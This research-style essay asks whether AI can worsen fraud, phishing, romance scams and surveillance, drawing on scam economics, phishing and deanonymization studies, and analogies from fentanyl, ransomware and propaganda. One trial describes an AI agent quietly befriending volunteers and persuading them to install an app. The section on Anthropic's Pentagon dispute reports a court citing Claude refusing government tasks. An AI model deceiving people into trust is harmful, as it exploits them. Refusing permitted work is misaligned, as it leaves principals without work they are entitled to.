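Some people escape fraud because talking to them isn't worth a scammer's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails that offer the reader a share of a hidden fortune. In one online collection, 51 per cent of them gave Nigeria as the source of the money, although many people associate the country with this scam. Scammers invent the rest of the story, so they could surely name another country.

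Herley argues that the scammer wants most people to ignore the email. Sending it costs almost nothing, but each reply begins a long correspondence, which wastes the scammer's time if the person becomes suspicious before paying. An absurd story deters such people at the start, and those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

Suppose that a scammer can send either an absurd email or a believable one, and that each victim pays $2,000.

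| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit if a conversation costs $100 | Profit if it costs $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $10,000 | $19,900 |
| Believable | 1,000 | 20 | −$60,000 | $39,000 |

A scammer who writes every reply himself makes more money with the absurd email than with the believable one. If an AI system can handle the conversation for $1, the believable email becomes more profitable, and the number of victims doubles from 10 to 20. The ten extra victims would have paid before if he had pursued them, but finding them among 1,000 replies cost too much.

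In one of Herley's examples, one person in a hundred would pay, a success brings in nine times what a failed attempt costs, and the scammer can identify good prospects fairly well but not perfectly. He then makes the most money by pursuing only 34 per cent of the people who would pay. If an attempt costs an eleventh as much, the same formula gives 82 per cent. Herley wrote that "there's little point in restraint" when failed attempts cost nothing.

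Herley offers a theory about why scammers write as they do, and he didn't test whether believable emails would have earned scammers less. They may just have copied emails that had worked before. But the argument about AI relies only on the fact that anyone who answers scam replies by hand has to spend time on people who never pay.

Using AI to talk to victims would also weaken a defence against scams. Volunteers known as scambaiters pretend to be interested in order to waste scammers' time, and Herley recommended doing this on a larger scale. This tactic achieves little against a machine that can talk to everyone at once for almost nothing.

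### Can AI fool more people?

Phishing trials give some idea of whether AI can widen the pool, and the early results were mixed. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that between 30 and 44 per cent of people clicked on a link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19 to 28 per cent for generic phishing emails. For emails that people had designed using a set of psychological rules, the figure was 69 to 79 per cent.

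A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested "spear phishing", which uses emails tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each person in its group and wrote them an email. Of that group, 54 per cent clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for an ordinary scam email.

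With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, so the trial doesn't compare AI with a person who studies each target. It does give a good idea of the difference in cost. The researchers took 34 minutes to look into one person and write to them by hand, while the AI tool did it for about four cents.

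*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger and more realistic test on about 7,700 staff at a university. The staff hadn't volunteered, but they had been warned that phishing exercises were coming.

| Email | Emails delivered | Click rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
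| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The first two rows support the sceptics, because AI does no better than people at writing the kind of mass email that people already write. But tailoring more than doubled the click rate, and AI can tailor emails to thousands of people. The human expert's emails did better still, but writing 100 of them took 11 hours and 40 minutes. In that time the AI system, running on one graphics processor, could write about 930. At the click rates in the trial, the expert would get 24 clicks and the AI system about 93.

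The system used fairly small models that anyone can download, because a criminal might want to avoid leaving traces with an AI company. More capable models would probably have done better. On the other hand, the researchers arranged for the university's spam filter to let the emails through. This probably made little difference to the result, because the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when they tested it separately.

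Not every click leads to a theft, either. Heiding and colleagues estimated what clicks are worth by assuming that 2.35 per cent lead to a payment, each of $136. On those figures, a phisher in Russia who wrote expert emails by hand would earn $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while one who automated everything would earn $95 an hour more. The 2.35 per cent comes from legitimate marketing, so the exact profits are unreliable. Heiding and colleagues add that large profits may last only until people adapt, and on the fishing model competition would erode them too.

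AI can also help to block these messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, more than most people would tolerate, would still have a 15 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in a test that small.

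### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends the victim online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations in South-East Asia. Many were trafficking survivors whom criminals had forced to send the messages.

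In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff spent their time finding targets and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text. They asked early about a target's job, family and investments, and dropped people who had little money, doubted them or answered slowly. Herley described the same way of saving effort, but the evidence here is better because the workers explained it themselves. If AI made the weeks of conversation take much less work, gangs could keep talking to many of the people they now drop.

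From late 2024 onwards, researchers asked 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, draft replies and translate. Translation had already widened the pool of potential victims, because workers could now write fluently in Arabic, Spanish or French. But nobody reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI. That may not have lasted, because AI prices were falling.

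Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They didn't know that one was an AI agent. On the last day, both strangers asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46 per cent (roughly ten people) installed it for the AI agent and 18 per cent (roughly four) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI agent more and sent it most of their messages.

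The human partners were a poor stand-in for real scammers. They had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work at a university, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, one a puzzle game and the other a productivity tool, which could explain some of the gap. People will also install a free app for someone they wouldn't trust with their savings. Although the trial is good evidence that AI can keep up a friendship by text for a week without putting people off, it is weak evidence that AI does this better than a criminal.

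Even if AI took over all the conversations, the number of victims might not rise in proportion. Senior staff carry out the theft itself, and insiders thought this stage too important to hand to a machine. The interviews don't show whether these staff are already busy enough to limit the number of victims. Automation could also reduce one serious harm, because a gang that needs fewer workers has less reason to traffic them.

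### Are losses still rising?

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Crowdfund Insider, *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year*, 2026). That was 27 per cent more than the $12.5 billion reported in 2024. The Daily Hodl (2026) quotes FTC testimony that reported losses had risen in each of the last six years, and by nearly 430 per cent since 2020.

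A harm at its ceiling can't do that, unless people have become more likely to report it. More reporting could plausibly explain a single year's increase. According to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, law enforcement agencies believe that between 2 and 6.7 per cent of victims report their losses, and the FTC estimates the true annual total at $196 billion. On that estimate, victims reported about 6 per cent of the money they lost in 2024. If they had reported 8 per cent in 2025, that could account for the whole increase without any extra fraud. But the share reported would have had to rise more than fivefold to account for the growth since 2020, which is much harder to believe.

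The FTC's figures also suggest that the growth did not come only from more attempts. In 2024, the number of reports was stable, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. In 2025, reports rose from 2.6 million to about 3 million, but an FTC official also pointed to a sharp increase in people losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Some victims do reach a limit. The FTC says people who move their money to "protect" it after a fake security alert often lose everything they have available, but this evidently hasn't happened to plenty of others.

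These totals don't refute Herley and Florêncio's argument about phishing, because most of the money was lost to other kinds of fraud. Phishing and similar impersonation were among the most frequent complaints to the FBI in 2025, but investment fraud caused the largest losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Phishing may well have stayed near its limit while criminals found more lucrative ways to defraud people. Fraud as a whole got much worse after 2020, even though everyone was already receiving phishing emails.

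### How much of the rise is due to AI?

The growth began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI chatbots can't have started it. Other possible explanations are social media, cryptocurrency and the spread of scam compounds. The FTC's *Data Spotlight* (2026) reports that losses to scams on social media were eight times as high in 2025 as in 2020, a faster rise than for fraud as a whole. AI could have helped with any of these, but we can't tell from total losses how much it contributed.

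The FBI's report on 2025 was its first to count complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). PPC Land puts losses from all complaints at $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent, or about $4.3 billion, in a year. The AI cases made up about 4 per cent of total losses. Even if none of the recorded AI cases would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

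That is the best figure a sceptic could cite, but victims are poor witnesses, because someone who gets a fluent email can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. In the romance trial, a few volunteers briefly suspected their AI partner, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI agent, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Real victims seldom get that hint. They are more likely to notice a fake video of a celebrity than a translated message, although translation was one of the most common uses that scam workers described. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI confirmed AI's involvement in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and that the bureau said its count could be too low.

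The count can also overstate AI's marginal risk. A complaint may mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, even if he used no AI himself. And a gang that used AI to write to a victim might have robbed the same person without it. To measure the difference AI makes, researchers would need to compare similar gangs, or similar groups of potential victims, with and without AI. The phishing trials do this for clicks, but nobody has done it for money lost.

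Losses can also fall while AI improves. Australians reported losing A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022. Their government opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023 to coordinate banks, phone companies and police, and reported losses were down to A$2.0 billion in 2024. Losses might have fallen further without AI. But criminals could use the same AI tools against Australians as against Americans, so AI alone can't explain why losses fell in Australia and rose in the United States.

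## Can surveillance get worse where the data is already collected?

Scott McNealy made his "zero privacy" remark at the launch of a new Sun technology. According to a news report that Schneier (1999) forwarded in *Sun and Privacy*, McNealy also called consumer privacy a "red herring". He was talking about companies, which already kept records of what people bought and whom they phoned. But even data collection could still grow a great deal in 1999, before the iPhone, Gmail and Facebook existed.

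Years later, McNealy distinguished between companies and governments, which he hadn't done in 1999. IAPP's *Sun Microsystems CEO talks surveillance fears*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that he didn't mind what Google and AT&T knew about him, because he could switch to another provider. But he said it "scares me to death" when the tax or intelligence agencies know about his personal life. Even if both have the same information, a government can do more with it than a company can.

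Surveillance usually harms people through four steps. Somebody collects data, reads it, links it to a particular person, and acts on it. A camera in a bus station might record 50,000 faces a day, but nothing happens to the passengers until somebody looks at the recording, identifies one of them, and decides to question that person. People who say that privacy is already gone usually mean the first step. They may be right that most of the harm has already happened if being recorded is itself the harm, but if the harm comes from the later steps, we can't use the amount of data already collected to judge how much worse things can get.

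### The cost of watching people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. If they had all spent eight hours a day listening to recordings, they could have listened to each East German for less than three minutes a day, and many were guards, drivers and clerks. The Stasi also had well over 150,000 informants, but an officer still had to read their reports. To watch more people, the Stasi had to hire more staff, and its workforce roughly doubled between 1971 and 1989.

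The Stasi is an imperfect test of whether reading was the bottleneck, because collecting data also took a lot of work. Officers had to recruit informants, and most households had no telephone to tap. A modern government can collect far more data with far less work.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates how much cheaper it has become to follow somebody. It responds to *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days.

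| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 to $113 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 to $10 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 to $1.25 | $30 |

Police could track 770 people by GPS or 6,160 by phone for what it costs to follow one suspect with five cars. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new tracking method violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. They admitted that the factor of ten was somewhat arbitrary.

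Their figures leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data. Suppose an agent, at their rate of $50 an hour, takes ten minutes to review one day of a suspect's movements. Reviewing four weeks would cost about $233, nearly as much as the GPS tracking and almost eight times as much as the cheapest phone tracking. By Amdahl's law, making phone tracking cheaper would then save very little, while automating the review would remove almost 90 per cent of the combined cost.

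Conversations take longer to review than movements, because an hour of talk takes about an hour to hear. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) uses this difference to distinguish surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you met and what you bought, while one who spies on you reports what you said. According to the essay, the internet made surveillance cheap enough to apply to everyone, but spying still needed people to make sense of the conversations. Governments could search messages for particular words, but these searches were crude and easy to evade.

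AI can summarise a conversation and sort millions of them by topic. A government that has stored old messages could use it to find out who discussed a protest last year, even if it had no interest in those people at the time. The essay acknowledges that AI misses things and makes mistakes, but notes that people do too. The essay is a forecast and gives no measurements.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

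Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured what AI adds to the linking step. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, the researchers had an AI agent try to identify each person. It named 226 of them correctly (67 per cent), got 25 wrong and gave no answer for the rest.

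Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours. Three hours at $50 an hour would cost $150, or at least 25 times as much. That is well above Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten, though they proposed their rule only for location tracking.

In a second test, AI had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000. When the researchers set it to answer only if it was very confident, so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older method that didn't use language models found 0.1 per cent.

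All of this information was already online. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, but that AI has reduced the effort needed to use them. Until now, most people who wrote under a false name were safe because nobody would spend hours identifying them. People with little money were safe from tailored fraud for the same reason.

The results probably overstate how easily AI could identify a typical anonymous user, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying very hard to stay anonymous. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent named 9 of the 33 scientists correctly and 2 incorrectly, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right.

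People who have written more are also much easier to identify. The researchers split the posts of film fans on Reddit into two profiles and tested whether AI could match them. With 90 per cent of its answers right, it matched 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Better linking therefore makes each additional piece of data more useful, but people who reveal little are still hard to identify.

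AI can also harm people by naming the wrong person. Suppose police check 10,000 anonymous accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to people in their database. The software correctly names the owners of 450 of those accounts, but it also wrongly names someone for 1 per cent of the other 9,000. Those 90 false matches are one in six of the names it gives. If only 100 of the accounts belong to people in the database, the same software gives 45 correct names and 99 wrong ones. Police could reduce the errors by setting a higher confidence threshold for a match, but they would miss more of the people they were looking for. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find about 9 per cent of the matches, with 90 per cent of the names it gave being correct.

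### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI changes what happens to people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helped local governments prevent unrest. They compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts. One contract was for a police system in Heilongjiang province that had to cover at least 30 million people.

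Comparing places with more and less AI wouldn't show whether it helps the police to keep control, because police buy more of it after unrest. A place with a lot of AI might have a lot of protests even if the AI was working. The study instead used local weather, because certain conditions make unrest more likely on days when there is also unrest elsewhere in China. If AI helps the police to keep control, such weather should produce less unrest in places where the police already have more AI.

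An increase of one standard deviation in the AI that police had bought reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. When police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase in the combined measure reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect. AI bought by other parts of government, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference either.

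Cameras collect data, and facial recognition helps to read and link it. If the cameras had already given the police all the control they could get, adding AI wouldn't have reduced unrest further. China was already an authoritarian state with extensive surveillance, so someone could easily have said that privacy there was already gone.

The result for AI alone is only moderately strong. It is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level with some sets of controls, but only at the looser 10 per cent level with others. Although the weather was close to random, the decision to buy AI wasn't, so places that bought it may also have tightened control in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked for several of these, including earlier police hiring, and the result held. They stress that they aren't claiming AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

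Police hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Unlike the Stasi, which needed more staff to watch more people, these police forces apparently needed fewer.

### Police and the Pentagon in the United States

American police use similar tools. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* describes "real-time crime centers", which are built around software that analyses video and bring together cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors. Police use the centers to respond to emergencies and investigate past crimes.

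The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that one company, Flock Safety, scans twenty billion vehicles a month, uses AI to compare them and sends alerts to officers within seconds. Looking at each scan for one second would take people about 5.6 million hours a month, the work of roughly 35,000 full-time staff. One man's arrest ended in a $35,000 settlement with the officer, and the judge reportedly said Flock had made a mistake. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and a full account would also have to include the crimes that police solved or prevented.

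In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether a company could put limits on such uses. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The negotiations failed, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

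The government argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that trained its own restrictions into the product. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, agreed by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority said the Pentagon couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed, because Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

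Anthropic says it restricts its models to reduce misuse, and it argued that the exclusion was arbitrary, unauthorised and unconstitutional. In August, a federal judge in California had already ruled largely in its favour on a separate designation, finding that the government had violated the company's right to free speech (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

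The case is weak evidence about surveillance itself, because the judges were deciding whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and their ruling doesn't show that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. But the disagreement matters if some forms of mass surveillance are lawful. In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long-term surveillance took so many people that police rarely attempted it. With AI, a government that follows every law could therefore do much more than lawmakers expected when they wrote those laws.

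### Where the claim holds

The saturation claim is right about people already under close surveillance. If a team of officers listens to all of a dissident's calls and follows her everywhere, AI may save the officers time, but she has little privacy left to lose. AI also adds little where ordinary software already reads the data and acts on it, as when a camera checks number plates against a list of stolen cars. Nobody needs AI to identify people who post under their own names.

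The claim may also be right where the government already has more leads than it can follow. Suppose a police force has 500 suspects but only enough officers to arrest 50 people a month. If AI finds another 5,000 suspects, the police still arrest 50 a month. The number of officers, or perhaps of judges or prison cells, limits the arrests.

But AI could still change which 50 people the police arrest. If they have been arresting whichever protesters were easiest to find, and they start using AI to identify the organisers, the same number of arrests could do much more damage to the opposition. The police could also do more good with those arrests if AI helps them find violent criminals instead.

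Governments can also punish people without officers or prisons, so a shortage of prison cells limits only some of the harm they can do. A computer can cancel a travel permit, freeze a bank account or flag a job application, and it can do this to 5,000 people almost as easily as to 50.

### Does self-censorship need enforcement?

People may also stop saying what they think because they expect to be watched. Schneier on Security says that constant surveillance makes people conform and censor themselves, but gives no evidence. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney offers some. He found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was monitoring. Visits fell even though the government hadn't announced any punishment for reading the articles.

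The Chinese results suggest that being recorded isn't always enough to deter people. Beraja and colleagues found no reduction in unrest from cameras alone. If the fear of being filmed kept people from protesting, there should have been one, because people can see cameras. Perhaps people worry less about being filmed than about being identified, or perhaps the AI worked by helping police find protesters and had little to do with fear. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Joining a protest is also a bigger decision than reading an article.

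Self-censorship probably depends on what people believe will happen to them, which can differ a lot from what the government does. AI can't do much more to silence someone who already assumes the police read everything. But it could silence people who feel safe because they think nobody would bother to identify them, even if the police never identify them.

This harm can grow even when the police can't punish more people. Suppose 100,000 people criticise a government anonymously, and the police can punish only 50 critics a month. Without AI, they punish people who use their own names, and the anonymous critics face almost no risk. If AI lets the police identify any anonymous critic, and they punish 50 of those a month instead, each one has a 1 in 2,000 chance of punishment every month. If that frightens half of them into silence, the other 50,000 face a 1 in 1,000 chance, which may frighten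 more of them. If 90 per cent eventually stop, the risk for those who remain is 1 in 200, although the police still punish only 50 people a month. This is one of the spirals that Glover described.

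## Did earlier technologies worsen problems that already looked severe?

AI is so new that researchers have measured little of its effect on fraud, weapons or surveillance. They have had longer to study older technologies, some of which arrived when a problem already seemed about as bad as it could get. People mostly remember the cases that ended in disaster, so these cases can show how a severe problem gets worse, but not how often that happens.

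### Fentanyl

In January 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was already calling prescription drug overdoses "a U.S. epidemic" in *CDC grand rounds* (2012). About 27,000 Americans had died of unintentional overdoses in 2007, one every 19 minutes. In 2014 overdoses of all kinds killed 47,055 people, according to *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026). Anyone who wanted opioids could apparently get them, so one more opioid might have seemed unlikely to change much.

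Overdose deaths reached 107,941 in 2022. Most of the increase came from illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Synthetic opioids were involved in about 3,000 deaths in 2013 and 72,776 in 2023, more than two-thirds of that year's total. Deaths have since fallen to a provisional 69,973 in 2025, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) gives an estimate of 66,937 for the 12 months to April 2026, which is still 42 per cent more than in 2014.

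Illicit fentanyl had reached American drug markets several times since the late 1970s, but the outbreaks were local and mostly short. RAND's *U.S. Deaths Involving Synthetic Opioids Are Unprecedented* (2019) explains that only one or a few capable chemists were making the drug each time, so the police could end an outbreak by finding them. *The Future of Fentanyl and Other Synthetic Opioids* (Pardo, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) describes what changed: simpler recipes spread online, China regulated its chemical industry poorly, and buyers could order the drug anonymously over the internet. Brookings' *The Opioid Crisis in America* (2020) argues that the threat came from the combination of these differences, none of which was very distinctive alone.

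Fentanyl was also extremely cheap for its strength. According to the RAND researchers quoted in Reason's *How Innovative Responses to Prohibition Set Off a Deadly Fentanyl Explosion*, an amount with the same effect as a kilogram of morphine cost less than $100 as fentanyl and at least $10,000 as Mexican heroin. Dealers therefore had a strong reason to switch, even though most of their customers would have preferred to avoid fentanyl.

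Pardo and colleagues conclude that synthetic opioids increased the number of deaths, not the number of users. Even if the number of people taking opioids could not have risen any further, the harm would still have grown because each dose became more likely to kill. Counting users would not have revealed this, just as counting scam emails does not reveal whether they have become more convincing.

Fentanyl doesn't explain the whole rise in deaths. Dasgupta cites an estimate that the Covid pandemic and its restrictions caused up to 49 per cent of the increase in 2020, which would be about 10,000 deaths. But annual deaths had already risen by more than 23,000 between 2014 and 2019. Kilmer, Pardo and colleagues (2022) also note in *Rapid Changes in Illegally Manufactured Fentanyl Products and Prices* that differences in deaths between states mirrored differences in fentanyl supply, whereas the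 pandemic hit every state.

The recent decline in deaths is further evidence that supply matters. Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggest that a disruption of the trade, possibly due to the Chinese government's actions, sharply reduced deaths in both the United States and Canada, though Dasgupta warns against single-cause explanations. In several western US states, however, deaths began rising in late 2024. Tanz, Whitley and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations*, found that fentanyl levels in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled by the third quarter of 2026 as powder replaced weaker counterfeit pills. People in treatment may not take the same drugs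 as people who die, but the timing is what we would expect if stronger drugs were killing more people.

Latvia's drug market also moved to synthetic opioids, but its recorded drug deaths did not rise permanently.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or computer until the victim pays. Hampton and Baig (2015), in *Ransomware*, trace it to a 1989 program that arrived on a floppy disk, scrambled the user's files and demanded a $189 cheque, posted to Panama. Few criminals copied the idea for more than twenty years. Computer crime was a serious problem by then, but criminals made money by stealing passwords, sending spam and renting out hijacked computers.

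One obstacle was collecting the ransom. *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023) describes attackers using premium-rate text messages and prepaid vouchers, because ordinary payments would have revealed who they were. Companies could also block payments. Around 2011, a crackdown on credit card processing ended most sales of fake antivirus software "almost overnight", as Hampton and Baig put it. Criminals could still have fooled people with the same software, so this is good evidence that difficulty collecting payment limited that scam.

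Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send without a bank, removed this obstacle. O'Gorman and McDonald's *Ransomware* (2012), written before most gangs took bitcoin, conservatively estimated that they were extorting over $5 million a year. In 2023 American financial institutions reported about $1.1 billion in ransomware payments, according to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a US Treasury analysis. Bitcoin accounted for 97 per cent of the reported payments from 2022 to 2024.

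The two totals are not directly comparable, because O'Gorman and McDonald thought the real figure was much higher than theirs, and FinCEN's total includes some attempted payments. But even if the 2012 figure was ten times too low, payments grew more than twentyfold. Bitcoin also made much larger ransoms practical. The median payment in 2023 was $175,000, which would have taken 1,750 prepaid vouchers worth $100 each. Gangs could now profitably attack companies and hospitals as well as people at home.

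The cryptographers Young and Yung explain the slow start differently. In *Cryptovirology* (2017), they argue that the 1989 attack failed because anyone could extract the key from the program and unlock the files. Later programs had similar weaknesses. Hampton and Baig think that ransomware needed strong encryption, anonymous communication and untraceable payment all at once. One of the 29 versions they compare, from 2010, had strong encryption but no way to pay in digital currency. Ransomware didn't take off until two or three years later, which suggests that encryption wasn't enough. Bitcoin wasn't enough either, since gangs also became better organised. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* finds that gangs operate like firms and have adopted modern revenue models.

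Young and Yung described ransomware in 1996, including a ransom in electronic money. Some people replied that it was pointless because the attacker would gain no more than by deleting the hard drive, and others that no victim would ever pay. The damage to the victim was indeed much the same either way, but criminals had little reason to attack strangers' files until they could make money from it.

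Ransomware may now be approaching a different kind of limit. Reported payments fell to $734 million in 2024 after police disrupted two large gangs. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* cites an analysis by Chainalysis, which found that gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025, while only 28 per cent of victims paid, a record low. Total payments hardly changed. More attacks can still make the problem worse when total payments stay flat, because a hospital that refuses to pay still loses the use of its computers.

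### Unwanted phone calls

When the US Congress restricted automated sales calls in 1991, it found that more than 300,000 solicitors were already calling more than 18 million Americans every day. In 2003 the government opened a Do Not Call Registry, and most legitimate companies respected it. Criminals had less reason to comply, but long-distance calls cost money and investigators could trace them.

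Internet telephony let a computer anywhere in the world dial thousands of numbers for less than a cent a minute and display a false caller number. The FTC told the Senate in 2013 that complaints about illegal robocalls, which play a recorded message, had risen from about 63,000 a month in late 2009 to about 200,000 a month in late 2012. YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls, estimated that Americans received 30.5 billion of them in 2017 and 58.5 billion in 2019, although its figures include wanted calls such as appointment reminders.

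A change in the law may account for some of the complaints. From September 2009 the FTC banned most recorded sales calls to people who hadn't agreed to them in writing, so people had more illegal calls to report. The ban can't explain why YouMail's estimate nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019. Neither can cheap calling alone, which was already common by then, so callers must also have been finding new ways to use it or new reasons to call.

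Estimates of unwanted calls levelled off at roughly 50 billion a year after 2019, and complaints to the FTC more than halved between 2021 and 2024. Phone companies had begun to verify caller numbers, and many people had stopped answering calls from strangers. Unwanted calls may therefore have reached a limit, but one far above the level Congress had already found intolerable in 1991.

### Radio and existing hatred

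The saturation claim implies that propaganda will have the least effect where people already hate the group it attacks. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) tested a similar prediction in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* by comparing places with a strong radio signal to similar places where distance or terrain made it weak.

Until January 1933 the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear those broadcasts. Once Hitler became chancellor, the Nazis took over the radio, and within weeks their broadcasts were winning them votes. Later, the broadcasts led to more antisemitic acts and more denunciations of Jews. They did so most in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite effect in places with little such history.

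So propaganda added most where hatred was already most severe. Perhaps people who already hated Jews learned from it that they could now act on their hatred safely. If so, fear of punishment or disapproval had been holding them back, and a survey of their opinions would not have revealed how much worse they could behave. The results depend on the places with good and poor reception being otherwise alike. But the effect reversed when control of the radio changed hands, and a fixed difference between the places would be hard to reconcile with that.

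Rwanda's civil war had begun in 1990, and there had been massacres of the Tutsi minority for decades. During the genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares villages where hills blocked the signal with villages where they did not. More people were prosecuted for violence where reception was better, and the study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total, to the station. More than half of the station's effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages, as killers recruited or joined others nearby.

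Researchers dispute this estimate. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argued that whether people could receive the station is a poor measure of whether they listened to it, and that the evidence about the station and its audience doesn't support such a large effect. Straus (2007) interviewed convicted perpetrators, who mostly said that officials and neighbours had recruited them in person. Perpetrators may not know or admit what influenced them, but the number of people prosecuted is also an imperfect measure of how many killed. We can be much less confident about the effect of radio in Rwanda than in Germany. Even if the higher estimate is right, about 90 per cent of the participation had other causes.

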